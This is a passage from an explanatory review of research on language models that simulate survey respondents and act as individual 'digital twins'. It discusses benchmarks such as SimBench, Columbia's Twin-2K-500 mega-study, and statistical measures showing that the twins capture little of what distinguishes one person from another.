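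Even a model that correctly gives each of 1,000 homeowners a 60 percent chance of supporting the cameras will predict that all 1,000 support them if the researcher asks for each person's most likely answer. This is reasonable if the aim is to be right about as many people as possible. Always predicting the majority view is right 60 percent of the time, while drawing answers at random with the correct odds is right only 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

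The best numerical predictions also vary less than people's answers. If a persona accounts for 28 percent of the variance in an answer, the predictions with the smallest squared error have only 28 percent of the human variance, or 53 percent of the human standard deviation. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on tasks that included economic games and personality questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked first at predicting individuals, and its predictions had 53 percent of the human standard deviation. Centaur-70B, a model trained on psychology experiments, had 93 percent but ranked 18th. A narrow spread therefore doesn't prove that tuning has damaged a model, because good predictions may also vary little when the model has little information about each person.

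Researchers can ask for random answers instead of best guesses and adjust the randomness with a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the software raises each next token's probability to the power 1/T, rescales the results so they sum to 1, and then draws one token. A temperature near zero almost always selects the most probable token. For a one-token answer, a temperature of 2 would exactly undo sharpening to the power 2.

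In practice, changing the temperature seems to do little. In *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, Özkan (2026) simulated Turkish survey respondents at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.3, and the standard deviation of the answers stayed at about half the human one. If tuning had merely raised the probabilities to the power 4, going from the lowest temperature to the highest would have cut the simulated share of a view that 60 percent of people hold from 99.6 to 78 percent. Özkan argues that a higher temperature makes the answers within one persona more varied, while the missing variety is between personas. Temperature also acts on one token at a time, so in longer answers it may change the wording without changing the opinion.

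Models are bad at choosing at random, even when they have the right odds. Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought* describes how they skew simple coin flips. It proposes having the model write a random string and derive its answer from that string. With reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, the results come close to true random sampling. The technique helps a pollster only if the odds are right.

### What comparisons of base and tuned models show

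The largest test of how well models predict the distribution of answers is SimBench. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of opinions, moral dilemmas, economic choices and other tasks, with participants from more than 130 countries. They gave 45 models a description of a group and a question, and compared the predicted shares of each answer with the human ones. The distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares, and the score is

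S = 100 × (1 − distance from model to people ÷ distance from even split to people)

A perfect prediction scores 100, and dividing the probability evenly among the options scores 0. Suppose people split 60/30/10 on a question. A model that predicts 80/15/5 scores 25, while one that predicts 100/0/0 scores −50, even though it has the most common answer right. (To avoid dividing by zero when people split evenly, the benchmark divides by the average distance for the whole dataset.)

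Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had the best score, 40.80. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below 0. Larger models generally did better, but more reasoning before answering made little difference.

Hu and colleagues then compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed, but the benefit shrank as disagreement grew. They measured disagreement by entropy, scaled from 0 (unanimity) to 1 (an even split among the options). Above about 0.8, tuning made the predictions worse. A two-option question reaches this level at a split of roughly 76 to 24, so the camera question, at 60 to 40, is well within the range where tuning makes predictions worse. The correlation between entropy and the benefit of tuning was −0.942, but this was calculated from averages over groups of questions,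 so the relationship for single questions must be looser.

In a further analysis, the loss of entropy from tuning lowered scores by 1.74 points on average, while tuning's other effects, probably including a better grasp of the instructions, raised them by 6.46. Hu and colleagues attribute the loss of entropy to the training objectives. Pretraining heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to something people do write, so the model has to cover minority views. Preference tuning penalises responses that graders dislike, and a model can avoid those without expressing minority views. This explanation fits the typicality account, but SimBench doesn't show whether graders' preference for familiar text caused the loss of entropy.

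Some failures look more like a shift in opinion than sharpening. The five best models all scored below 0 on a questionnaire about Machiavellian attitudes, perhaps because tuning discourages cynical answers. Asking about a specific group instead of the general population also lowered scores, by 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice but only 1.2 for gender. Scarce training text might explain part of this drop, although devout people write a great deal and the researchers deliberately chose questions on which groups differ.

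A weakness of the comparison is that the researchers read the base models' predictions from their token probabilities but asked the tuned models to state percentages. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of model on the same two tasks, using three pairs of open models and 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey. In one task, the model answered each question 100 times as a survey participant. In the other, it stated the percentage of people who would choose each option. The table gives the average error, measured by how far answers would have to move along the four-option scale to match the human distribution. An even split across the four options has an error of 0.582.

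| | Simulated answers, base | Simulated answers, tuned | Stated percentages, base | Stated percentages, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

Tuning made the simulated answers worse in all three pairs of base and tuned models, and two of the tuned models did worse than an even split. Their answers were also 8 to 14 times as similar in wording as the base models', even at a temperature of 1.5. Yet tuning improved the percentages the models stated, slightly in some cases and substantially in others. The tuned models still had the information about public disagreement, but their answers didn't reflect it when they answered as one person at a time. Claude Opus 4.6, which was tested only on stating percentages, had the lowest error, 0.267.

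The base models shrank the differences between demographic groups to about 70 percent of their real size, and the tuned models roughly doubled them. Sharpening to the power 2 could produce such a doubling, as in the example with the two parties. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a tuned model always writes as a helpful assistant playing the Democrat or the Republican, so the same character shapes every answer. Their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. They also gave the base models an interview to continue and the tuned models an instruction, so some of the difference between the two kinds of model may come from the prompts.

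Greater capability doesn't seem to solve the problem when models answer as individuals. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) compares simulated and human results in 15 social science studies. Three frontier models were less accurate than a smaller Qwen model at reproducing the size of experimental effects, and in one study every simulated participant in the same condition gave the same answer. Lost variety can directly cause such errors because the studies express effects as Cohen's d, which doubles if the standard deviation within groups halves.

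### Asking for the whole distribution

If tuned models are better at describing disagreement than at acting it out, researchers can ask them to describe it. In a method Zhang and colleagues call verbalized sampling, the user asks for several responses with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee instead of one. A tuned model still gives the most typical response to the prompt, but the typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied set. When writing poems, the preference-tuned Tulu model kept 66.8 percent of the base model's diversity with this method, compared with 23.8 percent with ordinary prompts.

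The researchers also had models play people being urged to donate to charity. With verbalized sampling, the simulated donations followed the human distribution more closely. GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small model trained on the human conversations.

The method is meant to recover the base model's distribution, which may not match the public's. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states and give a probability for each, the probabilities closely matched how often each state's name appears in a large collection of training text. For opinions, a close match to the training text would reproduce its gaps and imbalances.

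The stated probabilities may not be needed for variety, either. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all possible answers. But that comparison counted how many different valid answers a model produced, and a pollster also needs to know how common each answer is.

In July 2026, Özkan tested the approach on simulated populations, using profiles of 2,414 real Turkish participants in the World Values Survey. For each of four scenarios, Özkan had a model either generate the population's distribution directly or answer separately as 40 of these people. The most common option received 36 percent in the direct distributions and 69 percent when the separate answers were pooled. Entropy fell from 1.46 to 0.77, equivalent to a drop from about 4.3 equally popular options to 2.2. The pooled answers were most concentrated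 in scenarios with one obviously sensible choice. The experiment compared the two methods only with each other, so it doesn't show that the direct distributions were realistic.

In a comparison with real survey answers, asking for distributions brought the results 7 to 10 points closer to the human ones, on a 100-point scale, for models from three different families. But it overcorrected the spread, taking the standard deviation from about half the human value to between 1.26 and 1.37 times it. An adjustment that kept the average fixed reduced the standard deviation to 1.11 times the human value and slightly improved the overall match.

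Accurate totals can also come from memory. Özkan had a model predict a past Turkish election from voters' values. The vote distribution the model stated was very close to the official result, which it had probably seen in training. When the model voted as one person at a time, the largest party received 88 percent of the vote, while its true share was 42.6 percent. The survey had recorded almost the same values for supporters of two ideologically different parties, so the model could not tell them apart from their profiles.

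Özkan turns a distribution into individual answers by combining the overall share of each option with how well that option suits each profile. This needs only one model call per scenario, whatever the population size. Its accuracy for individuals depends on how well the model can predict which options suit which people, and the evidence that it can do so is weak. Predictions for subgroups were less accurate than repeating the national figures, and an irrelevant change to the prompt moved the average opinion by 1.49 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.13 points for a relevant change.

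As with shuffled predictions, getting the shares right doesn't show which person holds which view. If six of ten neighbours support the cameras, there are 210 ways to choose the six, and only one is right about all ten people. Choosing at random can even predict individuals less accurately than giving everyone with the same persona the average answer. If personas account for 28 percent of the variance, predicting the average answer for each persona would correlate 0.53 with people's real answers. Random draws from the correct distribution for each persona would have the full human spread but correlate only 0.28. Doing better requires information about how each neighbour differs from others who fit the same description, and a model that uses it.

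## Columbia's digital twins in 19 new studies

A model needs detailed information about each person to tell apart neighbours who fit the same description. Researchers at Columbia University collected such information for Twin-2K-500, the most comprehensive public dataset for building digital twins. Of its 500 questions, 14 are demographic and 279 come from personality tests, which measure traits such as extraversion, anxiety and the need to feel unique. Another 85 test cognitive abilities, and 34 measure economic preferences, partly through games in which participants share money. The rest are 48 questions from experiments on biased judgement and 40 about whether the participant would buy a product at a randomly chosen price.

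Toubia and colleagues started in January 2025 with 2,509 Americans recruited to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity. They spread the questions over three weekly surveys, then repeated the bias and pricing questions in a fourth. The 2,058 people who finished all four earned $37 each. Their answers reproduced nearly all the known results of the bias experiments, a sign that most participants paid attention. But the approach is demanding because it requires data collected specially for building twins, as *Synthetic Personalities* points out.

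For the first test, Toubia and colleagues left the bias and pricing questions out of the personas and had the twins predict the answers. The twins' accuracy was 72 percent, or 88 percent of the test-retest ceiling, but they reproduced only about half of the experimental effects. However, the test relied on well-known questions that may have been in the model's training data. One was the Linda problem, in which people often judge that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. A model trained on discussions of the problem can predict the usual answer without using the persona.

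### New questions for people and their twins

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 further studies with the same participants. They reported them in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, the first version of a paper they later retitled *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Science Advances published the study in September 2026. It had 1,784 unique participants, according to the journal's press release, which Scimex carried as *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*.

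Some of the studies replicated published experiments, while others were unpublished or newly designed. They covered topics such as hiring algorithms, luxury goods, fake news, online privacy and the creativity of ideas for apps. The researchers registered 164 outcomes in advance. They surveyed the participants between April and June 2025, so the answers could not have been in the training data of GPT-4.1, the model used for the twins.

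The researchers gave each participant's twin the survey that the person had completed, with the answers removed, and had the twin fill it in. If a study randomly assigned people to different versions of a question, the twin received the same version as its human counterpart. The researchers prompted the model to stay consistent with the person's past answers and to allow for human "cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases".

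To find out what the personal data contributed, Peng and colleagues repeated the simulations with less of it:

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full persona | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic answers | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None, with random answers instead of a model | 0.629 | about 0 |

GPT-4.1 scored 0.734 when given no information about the people it was simulating. Demographics added 0.012, and the hundreds of other answers in the full persona added only 0.002, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An accuracy of about 75 percent is therefore almost no evidence that a twin resembles its human.

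The full persona improved the correlation more clearly, raising it by about a third compared with demographics alone. The correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, so the twins distinguished between people. But a correlation of 0.197 is weak, and it is consistent with Ahn and colleagues' finding that these twins track roughly 4 percent of the variation.

### Why better ranking hardly raised accuracy

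One outcome in the study shows the contrast between the two scores clearly. Participants wrote about a recent experience and then rated how strongly they felt a lack of control. Predictions from demographics correlated 0.105 with their ratings and predictions from full personas correlated 0.555, but accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. On a seven-point scale, that is a drop in average error from 0.65 to 0.56 points.

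Errors of level are part of the reason, because a twin's predictions can rank people correctly and still be too high for all of them. However, even well-calibrated predictions reduce the average error slowly as the correlation rises. If the answers follow a bell curve and the predictions have the best possible level and spread, the average error is proportional to

√(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation. A correlation of 0.197 then reduces the error by only 2 percent compared with predicting the average for everyone. Reducing it by a fifth takes a correlation of 0.6.

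By this formula, raising the correlation from 0.145 to 0.197 should increase accuracy from 0.746 to about 0.748, which is what Peng and colleagues found. The formula is only a rough guide to an average over 164 outcomes, but it suggests the two scores don't conflict. The full persona improved the predictions slightly, and the accuracy score is too insensitive to show such a small gain clearly.

### How much the twins are worth

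Personal data did not improve the estimates of the population average. The twins' average answer was typically 0.352 human standard deviations from the real average. Asking only eight to ten randomly chosen people would typically give an error of about this size. As with synthetic polls, surveying more twins wouldn't reduce this error.

The twins did better against conventional machine learning. For 106 outcomes, Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard prediction method, on the personas and answers of some participants and used it to predict the answers of the rest. XGBoost needed the answers of about 180 people to match the twins' correlation, while the twins needed none. This is the strongest evidence in the twins' favour, because a company could use them to get some idea of who will like a new product before asking anyone about it. However, XGBoost needed only about 75 people's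 answers to match the twins' accuracy.

Even with 650 people to learn from, XGBoost's correlation stayed below 0.29. Peng and colleagues infer that the personas contain limited information about the new questions and that correlations above 0.3 may be unrealistic with this kind of data. But 650 examples are not many for working out which of 500 past answers matter, so a better method might extract more from the same personas. People's own inconsistency sets a much higher limit, a correlation of about 0.78 if 61 percent of the variation in their deviations is stable.

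The twins' performance also depended on the topic. Peng and colleagues labelled each outcome by its content and used a regression to see which labels went with higher correlations. Correlations were higher for questions about personality, conflict, cooperation and technology. They were lower for political questions, judgements of whether something is good or bad, and questions with a socially desirable answer. Only 6 outcomes measured personality and 12 were political, so these comparisons are less certain than the overall results.

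The twins did well in a study of consumer minimalism, the preference for owning few things. People who scored high on a minimalism scale preferred sparsely furnished apartments, and so did twins who scored high. The personas already included 12 answers about minimalism, so the twins had closely related information. Twins also predicted fairly well how people rated their own skill at combining numbers with intuition. But their ratings of how creative various ideas were did not correlate significantly with their humans' ratings.

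A person's party predicts their presidential vote much better than it predicts their opinion of someone who donates to both parties, which was one of the questions in the new studies. This may explain why the results on politics were weak even though GPT-3 had predicted presidential votes well.

### The five distortions

Peng and colleagues group the twins' errors into five distortions, the most general of which they call insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer, on average, to the answers GPT-4.1 gave with no personal data (a distance of 0.175 of the scale) than to the answers of the people they simulated (0.252).

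That comparison makes the twins look somewhat worse than they are. When people in the original study answered the same questions twice, their answers differed by an average of 0.183 of the scale, so part of the 0.252 difference probably reflects human inconsistency. We should also expect the twins' answers to vary somewhat less than people's, since the best predictions at a correlation of 0.197 would have only about a fifth of the human standard deviation.

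But the lack of variety makes the twins a poor substitute for a population. In a study about redistribution, almost every twin answered that their father had only completed high school. The personas didn't include fathers' education, so this may have been a sensible guess for each person, but it is implausible as a description of 2,000 American families.

The twins also stereotyped people. In a study of fees and surcharges, conservatives supported price regulation less than liberals did, both among the people and among the twins, but the twins exaggerated liberals' support. The model relied too heavily on political ideology even though it had hundreds of other answers from each person. The press release on Scimex describes the same tendency as answering like an average woman rather than a particular woman.

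The twins showed representation bias, meaning that they were more accurate for some groups than for others. Peng and colleagues calculated the accuracy of each person's twin and trained XGBoost to predict it from the person's demographics. They then varied one characteristic at a time to see how the predicted accuracy changed. Predicted accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views, or moderate religious attendance.

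Peng and colleagues think that these groups may be better represented in the training data. A simpler explanation for political moderates may be that their answers are closer to the middle of the scale. A twin that always answers 4 on a seven-point scale scores 1.0 for someone who answers 4 and only 0.5 for someone who answers 7. Comparing correlations within each group would help to separate the two explanations.

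The fourth distortion is ideological. The twins were more likely than the human participants to say that others are fair and trustworthy, and more willing to pay taxes for better healthcare. They were also less critical of people who donate to both parties, and sometimes viewed them favourably. Peng and colleagues call such answers "pro-human", and also found the twins "pro-technology". The twins objected less to hiring algorithms, for example, and considered online advertising less of a violation of their privacy.

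The privacy study also shows that results for a population can be misleading about individuals. As groups, twins and people ranked advertising practices similarly from least to most intrusive. But how strongly a person objected to a practice was almost uncorrelated with how strongly their twin did. A regulator could have used the twins to decide which practices to examine first, but not to identify who objected to them.

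Peng and colleagues suspect that the ideological slant comes from the underlying model. This would fit the earlier evidence that tuning both shifts and narrows opinions, though the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of tuning.

The last distortion is hyper-rationality. The twins showed far more knowledge of marketplace fees and recommendation algorithms than people did. In a study of how people use data in decisions, the twins chose the textbook behaviour much more often than people did, even though the prompt had told the model to allow for human limitations.

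In some experiments, the twins seem to have followed the research literature instead of the people they simulated. Earlier work suggests that reminding people about accuracy makes them less willing to share false news. The reminder had this effect on the twins but no reliable effect on the human participants. In another study, making organ donation the default strongly influenced the twins but not the people. This effect is among the most famous in behavioural science, so GPT-4.1 may have reproduced what it had read about it. A default for green energy influenced only the people. Following a default is not a sign of excessive rationality, so "hyper-rational" describes the twins' factual knowledge better than their behaviour in these experiments.

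These errors are also hard to predict. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly academics, managers and students, to predict the results of five of the experiments for both the humans and the twins. The respondents saw the average answer in the control condition and estimated the average in the treatment condition. The real effect fell within the 95 percent confidence interval of the average prediction in all five experiments for the humans, but in only two for the twins. Researchers therefore can't rely on intuition to correct a twin's answers.

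### Other models, temperatures and personas

Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro with the full personas, and none significantly outperformed GPT-4.1. This shows that a newer or more capable model is not automatically better at simulating individuals. The strongest current models are newer than all of these, so the comparison doesn't rule out later improvements.

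Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 gave the highest correlation of any version tested. This makes sense because random variation in a twin's answers is unrelated to the person it simulates.

A shorter persona worked about as well as the full one. The researchers replaced the raw answers with a summary about a tenth as long that gave scores and percentiles, such as one person's extraversion at the 26th percentile. With the summary, the model no longer had to infer how a person differs from others from dozens of separate answers. The correlation still did not improve significantly, so the twins' weakness can't be due only to the length of the persona or the difficulty of calculating scores from it.

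Peng and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on the Twin-2K-500 answers. Each training example contained the whole questionnaire with the answers hidden, and the model learned to fill them in. Because the model wrote the answers in order, it could learn how a person's later answers tend to follow from their earlier ones. The training did not produce significantly better twins, and it made the model worse at following formatting instructions.

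Peng and colleagues also built twins on Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on 10 million choices made by more than 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. To separate the effect of this training from that of personal data, they tested both Centaur and the original Llama with and without a persona summary. Centaur was more accurate than Llama, but twins built on it performed worse than those built on GPT-4.1. Adding the summary improved the correlation for both models.

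A model can therefore learn how people behave in experiments without learning how one person differs from another. But the test may have put Centaur at a disadvantage, because it was trained on one question at a time, while the new surveys contained many, and it had not been trained to use a persona. Peng and colleagues leave open whether training that addressed these problems would improve its performance.

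### Using twins that are not copies

Peng and colleagues conclude that digital twins are not yet "ready for primetime". They suggest treating twins as "comparative profiles", which can help sort people by, for example, how receptive they are to a policy, but can't reliably predict any one person's answers. They also think twins may be more useful as well-informed advisers than as copies of people. Gupta (2026) reported the findings for Science News in *AI agents aren’t ready to replace humans in behavioral research*.

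Researchers and companies can upload a survey to ExploraTwin, a platform from Columbia Business School's *Digital Twins Lab*, and receive answers from 2,000 of the twins. The answers might help them rank people for follow-up interviews, but asking a few dozen real people would usually give a more accurate estimate of the average answer.

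## Separating the person from the average in recorded answers

The low correlations in Columbia's 19 studies could mean that the twins missed something stable about each person, or that people answer too inconsistently for anyone to predict them. Ahn and colleagues distinguished between these explanations with questions that the same people had answered twice. They treat each answer as a sum of four parts:

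answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

The last three parts make up the person's deviation. The person signal is their general tendency to give higher or lower ratings than other people, and it is the same for every question. The person-by-item signal is the rest of their stable view on a particular question. Someone who likes jazz more than most people but dislikes cilantro has a positive signal for jazz and a negative one for cilantro. Noise is whatever changes from one occasion to the next.

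Suppose four neighbours rate street cameras and a new bus lane from 0 to 100, then rate both again a month later. Each neighbour's digital twin predicts the ratings. The noise column below applies to the first answers.

| | Item mean | Person signal | Person-by-item signal | Noise | First answer | Second answer | Twin's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, cameras | 60 | +5 | +10 | +10 | 85 | 85 | 75 |
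| Ben, cameras | 60 | +5 | −10 | −10 | 45 | 65 | 75 |
| Cara, cameras | 60 | −5 | +10 | −10 | 55 | 55 | 45 |
| Dev, cameras | 60 | −5 | −10 | +10 | 55 | 35 | 45 |
| Ann, bus lane | 40 | +5 | −10 | −10 | 25 | 25 | 55 |
| Ben, bus lane | 40 | +5 | +10 | +10 | 65 | 45 | 55 |
| Cara, bus lane | 40 | −5 | −10 | +10 | 35 | 35 | 25 |
| Dev, bus lane | 40 | −5 | +10 | −10 | 35 | 55 | 25 |

A researcher sees only the answers and the predictions. In the first survey, Cara and Dev both rate the cameras at 55, although without noise Cara would answer 65 and Dev 45. The researcher cannot detect that difference from the first survey alone.

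### Scoring only the deviations

Ahn and colleagues' score of 4.44 percent for Columbia's twins uses a measure they call de-meaned R²:

de-meaned R² = [correlation between (answer − item mean) and (prediction − item mean)]²

The correlation covers all pairs of a person and an item, and both subtractions use the human item mean. For Ann's first answer on cameras, the two deviations are +25 and +15. Over all eight pairs, the correlation is 0.33, so de-meaned R² is 0.11. The twins capture only that Ann and Ben tend to give higher ratings than Cara and Dev. The twins therefore predict 75 for both Ann and Ben on cameras, although Ann's and Ben's first answers are 40 points apart.

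Like any correlation, the measure doesn't depend on the size of the predicted deviations. If the twins predicted +5 and −5 instead of +15 and −15, their score would still be 11 percent. The score falls if a model's average answers are too high on some items and too low on others. For Columbia's twins, subtracting each item's average prediction instead of its average human answer raises the score from 4.44 to 5.70 percent, which is still low.

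Ahn and colleagues applied the measure to four public datasets: Twin-2K-500, Columbia's later studies, GPT-3's answers for participants in the 2016 American National Election Studies (ANES), and SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments with more than 400,000 participants. They tested Socrates, a model fine-tuned on 170 of the SocSci210 experiments, on the other 40. They also scored a predictor that uses no information about the person and gives the average answer of other participants. The last column gives the typical standard deviation of the model's answers to an item, divided by that of people's answers.

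| | Model | De-meaned R² | Accuracy, model | Accuracy, item mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia's studies | GPT-4.1 | 4.44% | 75.80 | 76.91 | 0.63 |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 5.28% | 72.65 | 75.56 | 0.58 |
| ANES | GPT-3 | 10.77% | 75.3 | 76.6 | 0.99 |
| SocSci210 | Socrates | 1.83% | 71.36 | 73.30 | 0.49 |

The item mean was more accurate than the language model in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. The details of the accuracy score differ between datasets, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The ANES result looks better than the others mainly because of two closely related questions, ideology and party identification, for which de-meaned R² was 21 percent and 19 percent. For patriotism, it was only 0.05 percent.

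The item mean has an unfair advantage over twins because calculating it requires other people's answers to the question. A company that wants to know what its customers think of a new product doesn't have those answers, which may be why it would use twins. The comparison still helps in interpreting accuracy scores. If a predictor that treats everyone alike can score 76.91, a twin's score of 75.80 is no evidence that it has captured anything about the person.

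### How much of a person is predictable

Asking people the same questions twice makes it possible to measure the noise. In the example, the first answers have a variance of 225 around their item means, of which 25 comes from the person signal, 100 from the person-by-item signal and 100 from noise. The noise on one occasion is unrelated to the noise on the other, so the covariance between the two sets of deviations comes only from the two stable signals and equals 125. The correlation between the deviations is 125/225, or 0.56. This is the stable share of the variance, and no predictor can be expected to achieve a higher de-meaned R².

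The person signal is each neighbour's average deviation over the two items, which is +5 for Ann and Ben and −5 for Cara and Dev on both occasions. Subtracting it from each deviation leaves a remainder, and the part of that remainder that recurs on the second occasion is the person-by-item signal.

Ahn and colleagues did the equivalent with a statistical model of 49 Twin-2K-500 questions, which people had answered twice, typically about four weeks apart. They found that 61.2 percent of the variance in deviations is stable. Only 6.4 percentage points of that come from how high each person tends to answer (the person signal). The other 54.8 come from how each person answers particular questions (the person-by-item signal), so most of what reliably distinguishes one person from another is specific to the question.

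Human inconsistency therefore can't explain the twins' poor results. GPT-4.1-mini's score of 5.28 percent is about a twelfth of what is possible.

The twins did worst on the person-by-item signal, the largest part, recovering only about 10 percent of it, compared with 32 percent of the person signal. People's own earlier answers to the same questions, which the model never saw, recovered 58 percent of the person-by-item signal and 88 percent of the person signal.

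The earlier answers don't reach 100 percent because they contain noise too. The share of the person-by-item signal that one earlier answer can recover is roughly

signal ÷ (signal + noise) = 54.8 ÷ (54.8 + 37.5) = 0.59

The noise here is 37.5 points instead of the full 38.8 because the other 1.3 points come from shifts in a person's general level between occasions. In the example, the same formula gives one half. This result shows that a large part of the signal is there to be predicted, although a new question has no earlier answer to predict it from.

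Participants in Columbia's later studies answered the questions only once, so Ahn and colleagues had to assume that the participants' deviations were as stable as those in Twin-2K-500. On that assumption, the twins recovered 9 percent of the person-by-item signal. If only 40 percent of the variance were stable, the figure would be about 16 percent, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumption.

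### Richer personas and other models

In Columbia's studies, de-meaned R² was 0.10 percent with an empty persona, 2.19 percent with demographics and 4.44 percent with the full persona, about double the score with demographics. The gap was smaller for person-by-item signal, where the full persona recovered 4.31 points, demographics alone recovered 3.11, and a summary of each person's psychological test results recovered 2.46.

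On this measure too, none of the newer models beat GPT-4.1. They scored between 2.19 and 3.44 percent. GPT-4.1's best result partly reflects its temperature of zero, because at the default temperature it scored 3.05 percent, which is within the newer models' range. Instructions to reason step by step raised its score at the default temperature to 3.86 percent but slightly lowered its score at temperature zero. On Twin-2K-500, changing the model, prompt or output format gave scores between 3.87 and 6.21 percent.

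Ahn and colleagues used ridge regression to test whether the personal records contained more information than the language models extracted. Ridge regression is a standard method that predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of many variables while keeping the weights small. For each question, they fitted the weights on some participants' records and answers, then predicted the answers of others. The regression reached a de-meaned R² of 9.00 percent in Columbia's studies and 15.35 percent in Twin-2K-500, two to three times the language models' scores.

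Like the item mean, the regression had other people's answers to the target question, which the language model lacked. Its result is therefore better evidence of how much information the records contain than of which method is better. The records contain at least as much information about people's deviations as the regression found, and possibly more, because ridge regression can only add up the separate effects of variables. Still, 15.35 percent is only a quarter of the stable variance.

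### Fine-tuning widened the answers but lost the person

For Columbia's studies, Ahn and colleagues compared the ordinary GPT-4.1 twins with a version of GPT-4.1 that Peng and colleagues had fine-tuned on the participants' Twin-2K-500 answers. Fine-tuning raised the typical spread of answers from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread, but recovery of the person-by-item signal fell from 4.31 to 1.71 points. The item averages also became less accurate. Their correlation with the human averages fell from 0.77 to 0.59, and the average gap between the two grew from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale.

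That last figure may be unusually bad. Two other versions of the fine-tuned model, run at a higher temperature, increased the gap by only one or two points. But both still had a lower de-meaned R² than the untuned model, so the loss of individual information was not limited to one setting. In Twin-2K-500, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini lost even more of the person-by-item signal, which fell from 5.67 to 0.52 points, while its spread rose from 58 to 72 percent of the human spread.

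SocSci210 has far more training data, so researchers can test whether a model learns something about people that carries over to new questions. Ahn and colleagues compared two versions of Socrates with GPT-4o-mini, which had no training on these experiments. The table gives de-meaned R².

| | 170 training studies | 40 held-out studies |
|---|---|---|
| Socrates, trained to imitate people's answers | 7.57% | 0.73% |
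| Socrates, trained to prefer people's answers to alternatives | 3.65% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.50% | 1.77% |

The imitation-trained version was five times as good as GPT-4o-mini on the experiments from its training, but worse on new ones. The correlation between its item means and the human ones dropped similarly, from 0.91 to 0.50. The model seems to have learned how people answer the training questions, and little of that transferred. Socrates wasn't trained from GPT-4o-mini, so comparing the two doesn't isolate what the training changed, but the drop from training experiments to new ones is clear without that comparison.

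Fine-tuning can work when the model trains on answers to the same questions it will be tested on. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers, including their answers to the target questions from the General Social Survey. Its accuracy on new people rose from 69.0 to 75.2 percent. The ridge regression had the same advantage, which a researcher with a new question would not have.

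### Why a human-like spread is a poor guide

Peng and colleagues propose measuring progress by comparing the spread of twins' answers with the spread of people's answers. This benchmark makes sense for simulating a population, but it can be misleading for predicting individuals.

Let σ be the standard deviation of people's answers to an item. Suppose the predictions have the right average, a standard deviation of k × σ, and a correlation of r with the answers. Their average squared error is then

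σ² × (1 + k² − 2rk)

The average squared error is smallest when k equals r. The best linear predictions therefore have r times the human spread and an error of σ² × (1 − r²). Predicting the item mean for everyone (k = 0) gives an error of σ². When k exceeds 2r, the predictions are worse than the item mean.

In the example, the neighbours' answers to each item have a standard deviation of 15, and so do the twins' predictions. By the usual test, the twins have exactly the right spread. But the predictions correlate with the answers at only 0.33, so a standard deviation of 5 would minimize the squared error. The original predictions have an average squared error of 300, compared with 225 for the item mean. Shrinking the predictions toward the item mean until their standard deviation is 5 reduces the error to 200 without changing the correlation.

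Real twins have a correlation near 0.2 and a spread near 0.6. Their answers vary too little to represent a population, but about three times as much as their correlation with individuals justifies. By the formula, their squared error is 12 percent larger than the item mean's, even if their averages are exactly right. This helps explain why the item mean did better in all four datasets. In each one, the spread is larger than twice the correlation implied by de-meaned R². The doubled correlation is 0.42 for Columbia's studies, 0.46 for Twin-2K-500, 0.66 for ANES and 0.27 for SocSci210.

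The spreads are medians across questions and the correlations pool all questions, so these figures describe a typical question. On some questions, the twins may have enough information about each person to justify their spread. The formula also applies to squared error in numerical predictions, whereas the accuracy scores use absolute error or exact matches.

Widening the predictions without improving the correlation makes them less accurate for individuals, as happened with the fine-tuned GPT-4.1. It also would not fully match the predicted distribution to the population's. In Columbia's studies, about a third of the squared distance between the twins' and people's distributions typically came from differences in shape, which remain after correcting the average and the spread.

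Making a good guess for each person and simulating a realistic population therefore require different outputs, even from the same model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar conflict in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, where they tested 11 models on questions about party preference, immigration and religion, and on reactions to a company's stock collapse. Adding information about each person sometimes made individual predictions more accurate but moved the overall distribution further from the human one.

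### Why Stanford's results look better than Columbia's

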